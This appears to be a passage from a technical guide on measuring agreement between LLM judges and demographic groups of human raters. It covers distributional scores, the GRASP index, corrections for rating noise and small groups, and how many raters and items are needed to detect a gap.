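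EMD = Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|, for k from 1 to K − 1

s = 1 − EMD / (K − 1)

Pₖ is the total probability that the judge gives to the lowest k points, and Qₖ is the share of the group that chose one of those points. The largest possible EMD is K − 1, when the judge is certain of one end of the scale and the whole group chooses the other. The score s therefore runs from 0 to 1. For the Reddit comment, the running totals are:

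| | Point 1 | Points 1–2 | Points 1–3 | Points 1–4 | EMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.99 | |
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
| Difference from men | 0 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | |
| Difference from women | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 1.45 |

For the men, s is 1 − 0.97/4, or about 0.76. For the women it is 1 − 1.45/4, or about 0.64.

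The judge's probability-weighted mean answer is 3.47, which is 0.97 points above both the men's mean and the women's mean. This difference accounts for all of the men's EMD. The women's EMD is 0.48 larger because of the shape of their distribution. Three of the four women chose an end of the scale, while the judge put 92% of its probability on points 3 and 4.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used this score to compare models with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 opinion poll questions. They chose it because other common measures of the difference between distributions ignore the order of the answers. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is no closer to the group on those measures than one that answers "not at all".

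That objection doesn't apply when the answers have no order. For these questions, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. For ordered scales, it uses the earth mover's distance (EMD) divided by its maximum possible value.

Comparing EMDs across scales of different lengths can mislead unless each is divided by the largest possible distance on its scale. In a competition that Leonardelli and colleagues ran, the top system had an EMD of 0.75 on a six-point sarcasm scale and 1.20 on an eleven-point scale of how closely two questions matched in meaning. Dividing by the largest possible distances, 5 and 10, gives 0.15 and 0.12, so the system did slightly better on the second task even though its raw EMD was higher.

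The weakness of s is that it favors vague predictions. A judge that gave each of the five answers a 20% probability, without reading the comment, would score 0.78 for the men and 0.85 for the women. Both scores are higher than Llama's, and the gap between men and women is reversed. Occhipinti and colleagues warn of this effect and check their results by counting how often the judge's most likely answer is also the group's most common one. Evaluators should run the same check and report the score of a judge that gives every answer equal probability next to the real judge's score.

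Santurkar and colleagues found that the early OpenAI model ada scored between 0.79 and 0.82 across five political groups, while the later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, scored between 0.66 and 0.72. Spread may also explain part of this difference, because training on human feedback tends to concentrate a model's probability on one or two answers, which lowers s for any divided group.

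An evaluator can get a judge's distribution in two ways. Occhipinti and colleagues read the probability that the model assigned to each answer's letter, after checking that the five letters together received nearly all of the probability. If a provider doesn't reveal those probabilities, the evaluator can run the judge many times on each item and count its answers. When the judge gives the same answer every time, the EMD is the average distance between that answer and the group's individual ratings.

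### Agreement within a group and across groups

A low agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well the group's members agree with each other. Prabhakaran and colleagues designed GRASP, short for group associations in perspectives, to compare groups of human raters in this way. It has three parts:

- Agreement within the group, for which they mainly use Krippendorff's alpha.
- Agreement across groups, calculated in the same way except that each pair has one rater from inside the group and one from outside.
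- The ratio of the two, which they call the group association index.

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

An index of about 1 means that members agree with each other no more than they agree with outsiders. A higher index suggests a shared perspective. An index below 1 means that members agree more with outsiders than with each other, so the group may combine people with quite different views. These are some of the results for DICES-350:

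| Group | Raters | Agreement within | Agreement across | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men and Latina women both have a high index, but Latina women agree more with raters outside their group than white men do. The index alone doesn't show this difference, so reports should always include the two figures used to calculate it.

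Prabhakaran and colleagues test whether an index could be due to chance by shuffling the demographic profiles among the raters while leaving the ratings unchanged. They recalculate the index after each shuffle and count how often the random groups produce a value at least as extreme as the real one. All four results in the table were significant at the 5% level, before any correction for the number of groups tested.

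The index becomes unstable when agreement across groups is close to zero, because that agreement is the denominator and a small change in it changes the index a lot. In a second dataset, of offensive social media posts, the index was 2.17 for raters who gave their gender as "other". Only 41 of the more than 4,000 raters were in this group.

GRASP extends naturally to judges. The evaluator treats the judge as one more rater and puts it in the place of "everyone else":

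judge index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and the judge

Suppose a judge's agreement is 0.15 with both white men and Asian women in DICES-350, so there is no gap. The judge index for white men is 0.218/0.15, or 1.45. They agree with each other much more than with the judge, which means the judge has missed something they share. The index for Asian women is only 0.073/0.15, or 0.49, because they agree little with each other and so have little in common for the judge to miss.

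Prabhakaran and colleagues did not apply the framework to judges, but *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) extended it to raters' guesses about how members of another group would answer. Studies that treat a model as another rater make the same kind of comparison, without dividing people by demographics. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, people's agreement with each other averaged 0.61 on the more reliable tasks, and agreement between people and all but the oldest model ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. On the less reliable tasks, people's agreement with each other was 0.28, while those models' agreement with people ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

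A judge can have an index below 1, as on those less reliable tasks, without representing a group better than the group's own members do. Individual raters have quirks and lapses of attention. A judge without them can give ratings closer to the group's typical rating, and so agree with more of its members, while missing the minority view entirely.

Evaluators who use several judges should also exclude the judges' agreement with each other when measuring agreement with a group. In *M-GATE*, the average correlation was 0.83 between judges, 0.71 between human raters, and about 0.65 between a judge and a human. The judges shared rating patterns that the humans did not, so agreement between judges adds little evidence about how well they agree with any group of people.

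### Matching the measure to the use

The best measure is the one closest to what the judge will do. If it will only rank items, such as chatbot replies from best to worst, a constant offset is harmless and correlation is enough. If it will hide comments or block responses, the decisions at the cut-off matter more than the ratings. Guerdan and colleagues propose two measures for such cases:

decision consistency = share of items on which the judge and the group make the same decision

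estimation bias = share of items that the judge flags − share that the group flags

For the five comments rated earlier, with a cut-off of 3, decision consistency is 100% for group A and 60% for group B. The estimation bias is zero for group A and −40 percentage points for group B, although the judge's correlation with each group is 1.

Estimation bias is the better measure for reporting how common something is, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that a group would find unsafe. It's a poor measure of whether individual decisions are right, because a judge that wrongly flags five replies and wrongly passes five others makes ten mistakes but still gets the total right. The replacement test from *AltRA-Test* gives a pass or fail instead.

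Evaluators should choose the main measure before looking at the results. With five measures and ten groups, there are 50 chances to find a gap, and some gaps will turn up by luck.

| Use of the judge | Main measure for each group | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking items | Spearman's correlation with the group's mean | Signed difference |
| Making decisions at a threshold | Decision consistency at the actual cut-off, with kappa | Estimation bias |
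| Estimating how common something is | Estimation bias | Decision consistency |
| Estimating a group's average rating | Signed difference | Absolute distance from the mean |
| Estimating a group's distribution of opinion | s for ordered answers, total variation distance for unordered ones | The same score for an evenly spread judge |
| Standing in for an individual rater | Kappa for categories, distance from individuals for ordered scales | Agreement within the group and the judge index |

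## Why small groups look less well matched than they are

A judge can appear to agree less with a small group than with a large one even when it agrees with both equally well. Most studies compare the judge with each group's mean rating of an item. A small group may have only one or two ratings per item, and their mean is a poor estimate of what the whole group thinks.

### How noise lowers a correlation

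A group's true mean for an item is the mean rating the item would get if every member of the group rated it. In practice an evaluator has only a few ratings, so the observed mean is the true mean plus noise. The noise depends on which members happened to rate the item, and on their quirks and lapses of attention.

This noise has nothing to do with the judge, so on average it doesn't change how far the judge's ratings and the group's means rise and fall together. But it does make the means vary more from item to item. A correlation divides the shared variation by the total spread of both sets of ratings, so the extra spread lowers it:

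observed correlation = true correlation × √R

R is the reliability of the mean, which is the share of its variation that would recur with new raters from the same group.

Averaging n ratings leaves the true differences between items unchanged and divides the variance of the noise by n. If a single rating has reliability ρ, then ρ of its variance is true and 1 − ρ is noise, so the mean has reliability ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). This simplifies to the Spearman–Brown formula:

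R = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Two hypothetical groups, A and B, each have a true correlation of 0.7 with the judge and a ρ of 0.2. Group A has six ratings per item, so its mean rating has a reliability of 1.2/2.0 = 0.6 and its observed correlation is 0.7 × √0.6 ≈ 0.54. Group B has one rating per item, so its reliability is 0.2 and its observed correlation is 0.7 × √0.2 ≈ 0.31. The gap of 0.23 comes entirely from the number of ratings per item.

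| Ratings per item from the group | Reliability of the mean | Observed correlation when the true one is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.69 |

The observed correlation depends on the number of ratings per item, not the number of people in the group. If 500 people each rate different items, so that every item has one rating, the observed correlation is still about 0.31.

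The formula fits real ratings well. Movva and colleagues split the 112 raters in DICES-350 into random halves, whose mean ratings correlated at 0.95. That implies a reliability of about 0.25 for a single rating. From this, the formula predicts a correlation with the overall mean of 0.50 for one rater and 0.71 for the mean of three raters. The measured correlations were 0.51 for the median rater and 0.72 for three raters.

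### Distances grow in the same way

Suppose half of a group would rate a comment 2 and the other half 4. The group's true mean is 3, and the judge correctly answers 3. If only one member rates the comment, the observed mean is 2 or 4, so the judge appears to be off by 1 point. With two raters the average distance is 0.5 points, and with six it is 0.31. The judge therefore looks about three times as far from a group with one rating per item as from a group with six, even though it is equally accurate for both.

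Sun and colleagues measured this kind of distance on POPQUORN and found that models were closer to white raters' means than to those of Black or Asian raters. Black and Asian raters' mean scores also varied more. Averages of one or two ratings would vary more even if these raters saw the comments as white raters did. The study's statistical model didn't allow for the number of ratings behind each mean, so noise probably explains some of the gaps.

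The signed difference avoids this problem because noise pushes a group's mean up as often as down, so the errors cancel over many items. A small group's signed difference is less precise than a large group's, but it isn't systematically larger. It is therefore worth reporting even when it isn't the main measure.

### How much of a published gap noise could produce

Alipour and colleagues reported that GPT-4o mini's ratings on the POPQUORN offensiveness data correlated at 0.67 with white raters' mean ratings and at 0.42 with Black raters' mean ratings. Their version of the data has about eight ratings per comment, about 6.4 from white raters and 1.1 from Black raters.

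Estimating the effect of noise also requires a value for ρ. Pei and Jurgens report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29 for the offensiveness ratings, and alpha is a reasonable estimate of the reliability of a single rating. Assume, then, that ρ is 0.29 for both groups:

- White raters' means have a reliability of 0.72, so the true correlation behind the observed 0.67 is about 0.79.
- If the judge's true correlation with Black raters is also 0.79, and each comment has one rating from a Black rater, the observed correlation should be 0.79 × √0.29, or 0.42.

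That matches the published figure, but the calculation slightly overstates the noise. Comments that no Black rater saw drop out of the comparison, and some of the others have two or more ratings from Black raters. If raters received comments at random, the noise would be about the same as with 1.3 ratings per comment, and the expected correlation would be 0.46. Noise would then account for 0.21 of the 0.25 gap. This share also depends on the assumed ρ. Noise would account for the whole gap if ρ were 0.2, but only about half of it if ρ were 0.5.

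Other figures from the same dataset also suggest noise. GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.67 with the means of all raters, but 0.58 with men's and 0.61 with women's. This version of the data contains only men and women, so the judge's real agreement is unlikely to be lower with both groups than with everyone combined. The correlations are probably lower because each sex supplied only about half the ratings, which makes the means noisier. With ρ at 0.29, the formula predicts 0.60 for men and 0.61 for women.

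A similar gap appears when human ratings are compared with each other, without a language-model judge. Pei and Jurgens took their comments from an earlier dataset, Ruddit, in which other people had already scored how offensive each comment was. Those scores correlated at 0.66 with white raters' means and at about 0.4 with Black and Asian raters' means. Pei and Jurgens inferred that the Ruddit annotators were probably white. They may have been, but noise alone would produce nearly the same pattern.

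Noise in a group's mean ratings also reduces every judge's correlation with that group by the same factor. Alipour and colleagues tested six models on these comments, and the models' correlations with white raters ranged from 0.44 to 0.67. Each model's correlation with Black raters was 0.56 to 0.66 times its correlation with white raters. With ρ at 0.29, noise alone would give a ratio between 0.63 and 0.69. Because all six models were compared with the same noisy means, their results are not six independent confirmations of the gap.

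The gap may still be real. The calculation shows only what effect noise could have, and it assumes that Black raters agree with one another as much as the whole pool does. Other data suggests that noise is not the whole explanation. In the NLPositionality hate speech data, Black and Hispanic raters each supplied between one and one and a half ratings per item, so noise should affect both groups about equally. Yet GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.59 with Hispanic raters and 0.41 with Black raters. The margins of error overlap slightly, so this evidence is not conclusive.

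### Drawing equal numbers of ratings

The most direct remedy is to use the same number of ratings per item from every group. An evaluator planning a new study can recruit enough raters from each group to do this. With existing data, the evaluator can randomly draw the same number of ratings from each group for each item, calculate the gap, and repeat the process many times, averaging the gaps to reduce the effect of chance.

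Occhipinti and colleagues used this method, which they call density matching. For each text, they kept one random rating per group, because many texts had only one rating from a Black or Asian rater. They repeated the draw 20 times and averaged the results. They measured agreement with the similarity score s, which compares the judge's distribution of answers with the group's. A single rating puts the group's whole distribution on one point of the scale, while five ratings usually spread it over several. A judge that spreads its probability widely therefore scores better against the group with more ratings.

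The study covered base models, trained only to predict text, and instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow instructions. Before matching, the average gap in s between white and Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. After matching, the base models' gaps shrank substantially, and a few changed sign. The instruction-tuned models' gaps also shrank, but every one of these models still matched white raters best. The education gap reversed in only two of them.

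Most judges in use are instruction-tuned, so this result is some of the better evidence that a racial gap is real. It supports the order of the groups rather than the size of the gaps, which is also how Occhipinti and colleagues interpret it. When they compared only the judge's most likely answer with each group's most common answer, every instruction-tuned model again matched white raters better.

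Matching has three weaknesses. Each draw ignores about five in six of the white raters' ratings on POPQUORN. Matching also lowers measured agreement for every group, so the evaluator can interpret the gap between groups but not the level of agreement. Finally, groups with equal numbers of raters can still differ in reliability, because some groups agree among themselves more than others.

In DICES-350, for example, Krippendorff's alpha is 0.218 among the nine white men and 0.073 among the nine Asian women. If these figures are the reliability of a single rating, a judge with a true correlation of 0.7 with both groups would have observed correlations of 0.59 and 0.45. The real difference may be smaller, because consistent differences in harshness between raters lower alpha but don't affect the correlation when every rater rates every item.

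### Comparing a group with random sets of raters

An evaluator can account for group size without discarding ratings from the larger groups by comparing the judge's agreement with each group to its agreement with random sets of the same number of raters. Movva and colleagues did this for the ten groups in DICES-350 with a permutation test, shuffling the raters' demographic labels 5,000 times. The mean rating of 12 random raters is about as noisy as that of a real group of 12, so a small group no longer looks unusual just because it is small.

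In a crossed design, the random set of raters only needs to be the same size as the group. In a sparse design, it must also have the same number of ratings on each item as the group, or the noise in its means will differ from the group's.

This comparison shows whether a group is unusual, but it doesn't give a corrected figure for the gap. It is also weak when groups are small. For Latina women in DICES-350, random sets of the same size produced correlations with GPT-4 from 0.44 to 0.64, so a real gap would have to be large to stand out. If one group makes up most of the pool, it will also make up most of each random set, so the comparison is mostly with that group.

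### Correcting for reliability

An evaluator can also run the first formula backwards:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √R

With ρ at 0.29 and 1.3 ratings per comment, the correction raises the correlation with Black raters on POPQUORN from 0.42 to 0.71, compared with a corrected 0.79 for white raters. The gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.08. The correction also widens the margins of error, and the range that Alipour and colleagues give for Black raters goes from 0.37–0.47 to 0.63–0.80. The corrected figures are therefore compatible with no gap or with a gap of 0.15.

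The corrected correlation depends heavily on the reliability estimate. If Black raters' true ρ is 0.29 but the evaluator estimates it at 0.20, the corrected correlation is 0.85, and the judge seems to agree better with Black raters than with white ones. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in a comparison of correlations between psychological scales in people's and models' answers. The reliability estimates for short subscales were too low, which inflated the corrected human correlations. A corrected correlation can even exceed 1, the maximum possible for a true correlation.

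Ideally, the evaluator would estimate ρ separately for each group, since groups differ in how much their members agree. This requires items rated by at least two members of the group. If POPQUORN's raters received comments at random, fewer than three in ten comments have at least two ratings from Black raters, and about one in eight has at least two from Asian raters. When so few items are available, the estimate of ρ is uncertain, and it is better to report the corrected gap for a range of plausible values than for a single value.

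### Comparing the judge with the group's human ceiling

The human ceiling is the average agreement between each member of the group and the rest of the group. To calculate it, the evaluator removes one rater, recalculates the group's means from the remaining ratings, and correlates the removed rater's answers with those means. The evaluator repeats this for every rater and averages the correlations. Alipour and colleagues used this method for whole pools of raters, and it works the same way within a group.

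The evaluator then compares the judge with the same recalculated means. Because the judge and the human face the same noise, it cancels when one correlation is divided by the other. Return to the two groups with a true correlation of 0.7 and a ρ of 0.2, but this time give group B two raters per item, so that one remains after each removal:

| | Group A, six raters | Group B, two raters |
|---|---|---|
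| Judge's correlation with the rest of the group | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| A member's correlation with the rest of the group | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Judge's correlation divided by the member's | 1.57 | 1.57 |

The ratio is the same for both groups, as it should be. It is above 1 because a single rater is a noisy measure of the group's opinion, so exceeding the ceiling is not very impressive. In DICES-350, the yes-or-no version of GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the overall mean, higher than the median rater's 0.51 but lower than the 0.72 for three raters together. By the Spearman–Brown formula, GPT-4 matched the overall mean about as well as 1.6 raters would.

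The ratio equals the true correlation divided by √ρ, so it makes the judge look better when raters in a group disagree with each other. If ρ were 0.1 in group B instead of 0.2, the group's ratio would be 2.2, although the judge's true correlation with the group would be no higher. Reports should therefore give the ceiling and the judge's own figure as well as the ratio.

*AltRA-Test* turns the human comparison into a pass-or-fail test. For each item, it draws a panel of at least three human ratings, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much disagreement rises. In the default version with three ratings, a judge passes if the evidence shows that the rise is less than 10%. An evaluator can run the test separately within each group, and larger groups get no advantage from their size because every panel has the same number of raters.

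But few sparse datasets have three ratings per item from every group. If POPQUORN's comments were assigned to raters at random, fewer than one in ten would have three ratings from Black raters. The paper also recommends the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. In DICES-350, agreement is well below that for both Asian women and white women.

### Analysing individual ratings

The evaluator can avoid noisy group averages by comparing the judge with each rating separately. The expected distance between the judge and one member of a group is the same whether one person rated the item or fifty. A small group's estimate still has a wider margin of error, but the group's size doesn't bias it.

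Schäfer and colleagues analysed the POPQUORN data in this way, with a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual raters and between texts. On offensiveness, GPT-4o's ratings were 0.22 points further from Black raters' than from white raters', and Claude's were 0.19 points further. On politeness, the gaps were 0.14 and 0.15 points. There was no clear gap for Asian raters on either task. The gaps for Black raters are modest on a five-point scale, but noisy group means can't have caused them, so they are stronger evidence than the difference between 0.67 and 0.42.

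Comparing a judge with individual ratings doesn't remove the effect of disagreement within a group, which limits how many ratings even the best possible judge can match. Recruiting more people from the group doesn't change this limit. In about 219,000 ratings from five datasets, Alipour and colleagues found, as expected, that the judge was more likely to match a rating exactly when that rating was closer to the average of the rater's own group.

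Squared distance makes it possible to separate the two causes:

average squared distance from individuals = squared distance from the group's true mean + variance within the group

If the judge's score is half a point from both groups' true means, and the variance of ratings is 0.5 in group A and 1.5 in group B, the average squared distance between the judge's score and individual ratings is 0.75 for group A and 1.75 for group B. The whole gap comes from raters in group B disagreeing more with each other than raters in group A do.

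*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) proposes a method that spends a limited budget for human ratings on the groups where the model's errors are largest. The method uses total squared error, which combines the model's error with disagreement among a group's members. The paper acknowledges that the method will therefore also spend money on groups that the model already represents well but whose members disagree.

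An evaluator can estimate the variance within a group from items that at least two of its members have rated, and subtract it. Estimating the group's reliability and human ceiling also requires that second rating. When the budget is tight, an evaluator will therefore usually learn more about a gap by collecting two ratings per item from every group on half the items than by collecting one on every item.

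## How many raters and items it takes to detect a gap

A gap can also arise by chance, because a different sample of raters or items would have given somewhat different figures. An evaluator needs to know how large a gap chance could produce and the smallest real gap the study could have detected.

### A dataset too small to answer the question

Movva and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared five models with the raters in DICES-350. They removed 11 of the 123 raters for disagreeing with the majority more than 80% of the time. GPT-4 did best when it wrote a one-sentence analysis before giving its rating. The yes-or-no version of those ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the overall mean, which was higher than the correlation for about four in five individual raters.

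GPT-4 labelled 27 conversations safe that most raters called unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice, for example on health, law or money. It labelled 21 conversations unsafe that most raters called safe, and in 15 of those the chatbot had either made a biased statement or failed to challenge a hateful user. A judge with such clear tendencies could easily agree with some groups more than others.

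Even so, none of the ten race and gender groups stood out from random sets of raters of the same size. But the ranges covering 99% of those random sets were wide, such as 0.44 to 0.64 for Latina women. The comparisons for Llama and Gemini had the same weakness.

The width of a range shows roughly how large a gap the study could have detected. If chance results follow a bell curve, 99% of them lie within 2.58 standard errors of the centre, where a standard error is the typical error due to luck. Half the range for Latina women is 0.10, so the standard error is about 0.039. To have an 80% chance of falling outside the range, their expected correlation would have to be 3.42 standard errors, or 0.13, from the centre of 0.54. The study would therefore probably have detected a correlation below 0.41 or above 0.67. It would have detected a gap as large as the uncorrected 0.25 between white and Black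 raters on POPQUORN, but it could easily have missed a difference smaller than 0.13, such as the 0.08 that remained after correcting for noise.

Some groups are very small because Aroyo and colleagues balanced race against age but not against gender. The 104-rater version that Prabhakaran and colleagues used has 16 Black women but only 7 Black men and 4 multiracial women.

### Shuffling the demographic labels

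A permutation test shows how often a result would occur if the demographic labels had nothing to do with the ratings. Prabhakaran and colleagues chose it because common significance tests assume that ratings are independent, but ratings from the same person reflect that person's habits, and ratings of the same conversation reflect its content. Shuffling the labels among the raters keeps each person's ratings together, so both kinds of dependence remain in every shuffle.

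The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as extreme as the real one. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. Prabhakaran and colleagues count only the shuffles that are extreme in the same direction as the real result, so an evaluator who would have reported a gap in either direction should double that share.

The same method can compare two groups if the evaluator shuffles labels only among their members. Suppose the judge matches three raters in group A on 70%, 66% and 62% of items, and three in group B on 60%, 55% and 50%. The averages differ by 11 points, and the judge matches every rater in A more often than any rater in B. But there are only 20 ways to divide six people into two labelled groups of three, and two of them give a gap this large, one in each direction, so the p-value is 10%. With three raters in each group,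 this test cannot produce a result significant at 5%, however many items they rate.

### Resampling raters, items or both

A permutation test gives a p-value but no margin of error for the gap. Evaluators often use a bootstrap to get one. They draw a new sample of the same size from their data, allowing the same rater or item to come up more than once, and recalculate the gap. They repeat this a thousand or more times, and the middle 95% of the results form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

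The evaluator has to decide whether to resample items, raters, or both. Resampling items shows how much the gap might change if the same raters saw new items, while resampling raters shows how much it might change if new people from the same groups rated the same items. A claim about how a judge treats Black users in general requires resampling both items and raters.

Alipour and colleagues resampled the individual ratings in each pair of groups. On POPQUORN, this ignores that many ratings come from the same person, so the interval is likely to be too narrow for a claim about new raters. For the human ceiling's margin of error, they resampled the raters' correlations instead, which accounts for how the result could change with a different set of raters.

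Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, show how serious this mistake can be. They simulated studies in which people scored summaries of 100 documents, with three scores per summary and no real difference between the summarising systems. When three people gave all the scores, a standard test found a significant difference in about 40% of the simulations instead of the intended 5%. With 60 people, it did so in about 8%. Each person scored every system, so differences in how harshly people score cancelled out. They don't cancel between demographic groups, which contain different people, so the risk there is probably greater.

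Items can also come in clusters. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) checked a judge against two people on a sample of about 480 items, but the items came from only ten medical questions, 48 to a question. The study plan allowed for this with a standard formula:

design effect = 1 + (items per cluster − 1) × correlation within clusters

If that correlation were 0.1, the design effect would be 5.7, and the 480 items would be equivalent to about 84 independent items. The judge had a high kappa of 0.87 with the labels the two people settled on, but two people are too few to show how much other raters would differ.

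Several methods account for variation among both raters and items. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, use a multistage bootstrap, which draws items and then draws ratings within each item. They contrast it with the pigeonhole bootstrap, which draws items and raters separately and uses the ratings that the drawn raters gave the drawn items. For a crossed design, the pigeonhole bootstrap is the better choice because it preserves the link between each rating and its rater. For a sparse design, a mixed-effects model is usually easier. It estimates how much raters and items each vary, and includes both sources of variation in the margin of error. Steen and Markert recommend such models, and Schäfer and colleagues used one for their comparisons on POPQUORN.

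### Comparing two correlations with the same judge

Researchers sometimes infer a gap between two correlations because only one is significantly different from zero. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in their paper on *cocor*, a software package for comparing correlations, call this a fallacy. García-Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, gives an example using correlations between programming students' grades and the ratio of two finger lengths. The correlation was significant for the right hand (−0.22) but not for the left (−0.13). A direct test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.46, so the data gave no good reason to think the correlation differed between hands.

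Steiger's test is one such direct test. It applies when two correlations share a variable, as when the same judge's ratings are correlated with group A's means and with group B's. The first step is to transform each correlation so that its errors follow something close to a bell curve:

Z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The test statistic is then:

z = (Z_A − Z_B) × √(m − 3) / √(2 − 2c)

c = [r_AB(1 − 2r̄²) − ½r̄²(1 − 2r̄² − r_AB²)] / (1 − r̄²)²

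Here m is the number of items, r_AB is the correlation between the two groups' means, and r̄ is the average of the judge's two correlations. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose that over 350 items the judge's correlation is 0.60 with group A and 0.50 with group B. If the two groups' mean ratings have a correlation of 0.7, z is 2.99 and the p-value is about 0.003. If that correlation is only 0.3, z falls to 2.05 and the p-value rises to 0.04. The same gap is stronger evidence when the groups mostly agree, because chance in the choice of items then affects both of the judge's correlations in much the same way.

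García-Pérez compared ten tests of this kind in large simulations. Five of them, including Steiger's, kept the false positive rate close to 5% when the data were normally distributed. None of the five stayed accurate for every other distribution. Ratings on a five-point scale aren't normally distributed, so a result from Steiger's test is worth checking with a bootstrap.

A more serious limitation is that the formula includes the number of items but not the number of raters. The two groups in the previous section had observed correlations of 0.54 and 0.31 only because one had six ratings per item and the other had one. With 1,500 items, z for that difference would be about 9. The difference would appear again with new items, but it has nothing to do with how well the judge matches either group's opinions. Alipour and colleagues used Steiger's test on POPQUORN, and their significant results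 don't rule out unequal numbers of ratings per item as the cause.

| Procedure | What it resamples, shuffles or models | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test (Movva and colleagues, Prabhakaran and colleagues) | Demographic labels of whole raters | Whether labels matter among these raters, on these items |
| Bootstrap of the gap (Alipour and colleagues) | Individual ratings | New ratings from the same people |
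| Bootstrap of the human ceiling (Alipour and colleagues) | Raters' correlations | New raters, same items |
| Steiger's test (Alipour and colleagues) | Items, through a formula | New items, same raters |
| Design effect (*Why LLMs Give In*) | Clusters of items, through a formula | New medical questions, with only two raters |
| Multistage bootstrap (Homan, Korn and colleagues) | Items, then ratings within each item | New items, and new raters only if each rating comes from a different person |
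| Pigeonhole bootstrap | Items and raters separately | New items and new raters |
| Mixed-effects model (Schäfer and colleagues, Steen and Markert) | Differences between raters and between items | New items and new raters |

"New raters" here means more people like those in the study. No resampling method can show how kinds of people the study didn't recruit would have rated the items.

### Calculating the minimum detectable gap

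The minimum detectable gap is the smallest true gap that a study would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. The calculation is simplest if the evaluator correlates the judge with each rater separately and compares the groups' average correlations:

minimum detectable gap = 2.80 × SD × √(1/n_A + 1/n_B)

SD is the standard deviation of raters' individual correlations with the judge, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of raters. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for a test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detection.

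Movva and colleagues found an SD of 0.107 across their 112 raters. An average group in their study has 11 raters, which leaves 101 others:

2.80 × 0.107 × √(1/11 + 1/101) = 0.095

That gap is large on this measure, because GPT-4's average correlation with a single rater is only about 0.30 by the formula in the previous section. GPT-4's correlation with raters in one group would have to be about a third lower than with everyone else before a study of this size could be expected to detect the difference.

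For two groups of equal size, the same formula gives the number of raters required:

raters per group = 2 × (2.80 × SD / gap)²

Detecting a gap of 0.03 takes about 200 raters in each group. Halving the minimum detectable gap takes four times as many people.

| Raters in each group | Minimum detectable gap, one comparison | With a correction for ten comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.134 | 0.175 |
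| 25 | 0.085 | 0.110 |
| 50 | 0.060 | 0.078 |
| 100 | 0.042 | 0.055 |
| 200 | 0.030 | 0.039 |
| 340 | 0.023 | 0.030 |

These figures assume that the raters are independent of each other, resemble a random sample from their group, and all rate the same items. The result applies only to those items. The bell-curve approximation is slightly optimistic for very small groups, and with ten raters in each group the true figure is about 0.14.

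The calculation also assumes that individual correlations vary equally in both groups. The SDs within the ten groups ranged from 0.075 to 0.132, but with about 11 raters in a group, chance alone would produce SDs from about 0.06 to 0.15, so a single value of 0.107 is reasonable. If the smaller group's true SD were 0.132, the minimum detectable gap would be 0.115 instead of 0.095. The 0.107 estimate comes from one model on one task, so an evaluator with a different judge should estimate the SD from a pilot study.

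### Why more items can't replace raters

For a crossed design and a measure that averages over ratings, such as the match rate, the uncertainty in a gap has three parts:

variance of the gap = V_rater × (1/n_A + 1/n_B) + V_item / m + V_noise × (1/n_A + 1/n_B) / m

V_rater is how much members of the same group differ in how well they match the judge. V_item is how much the gap differs from item to item, and V_noise is the remaining variation. Adding items shrinks the V_item and V_noise terms but leaves the V_rater term unchanged. Adding raters leaves the V_item term unchanged.

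Comparing the seven Black men in DICES-350 with the other 97 raters gives a minimum detectable gap of 0.117. Part of the SD of 0.107 comes from the limited number of conversations, because a correlation over 350 conversations has a standard error of about 0.05. Without that error, the SD would still be about 0.095.

| Change to the study | Minimum detectable gap | Extra ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.117 | 0 |
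| Ten times as many conversations | 0.106 | 327,600 |
| Seven more Black men | 0.086 | 2,450 |

Even an unlimited number of conversations would only lower the smallest detectable gap to about 0.10, because seven raters are too few to show how much Black men differ from each other.

Having too few items also makes gaps hard to detect. Suppose the gap in match rates has an SD of 20 percentage points across items, because only some items concern race. Even with unlimited raters, the minimum detectable gap would be about 8 points with 50 items and 3 points with 350.

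Studies usually have a fixed budget, so the evaluator must decide how many items each person should rate. The estimates below are for detecting a gap of 0.03 in raters' average correlation with the judge, at two minutes per conversation:

| Conversations per rater | Raters in each group | Ratings in each group | Hours of rating in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 200 | 70,000 | 2,300 |
| 100 | 305 | 30,500 | 1,000 |
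| 50 | 453 | 22,650 | 750 |

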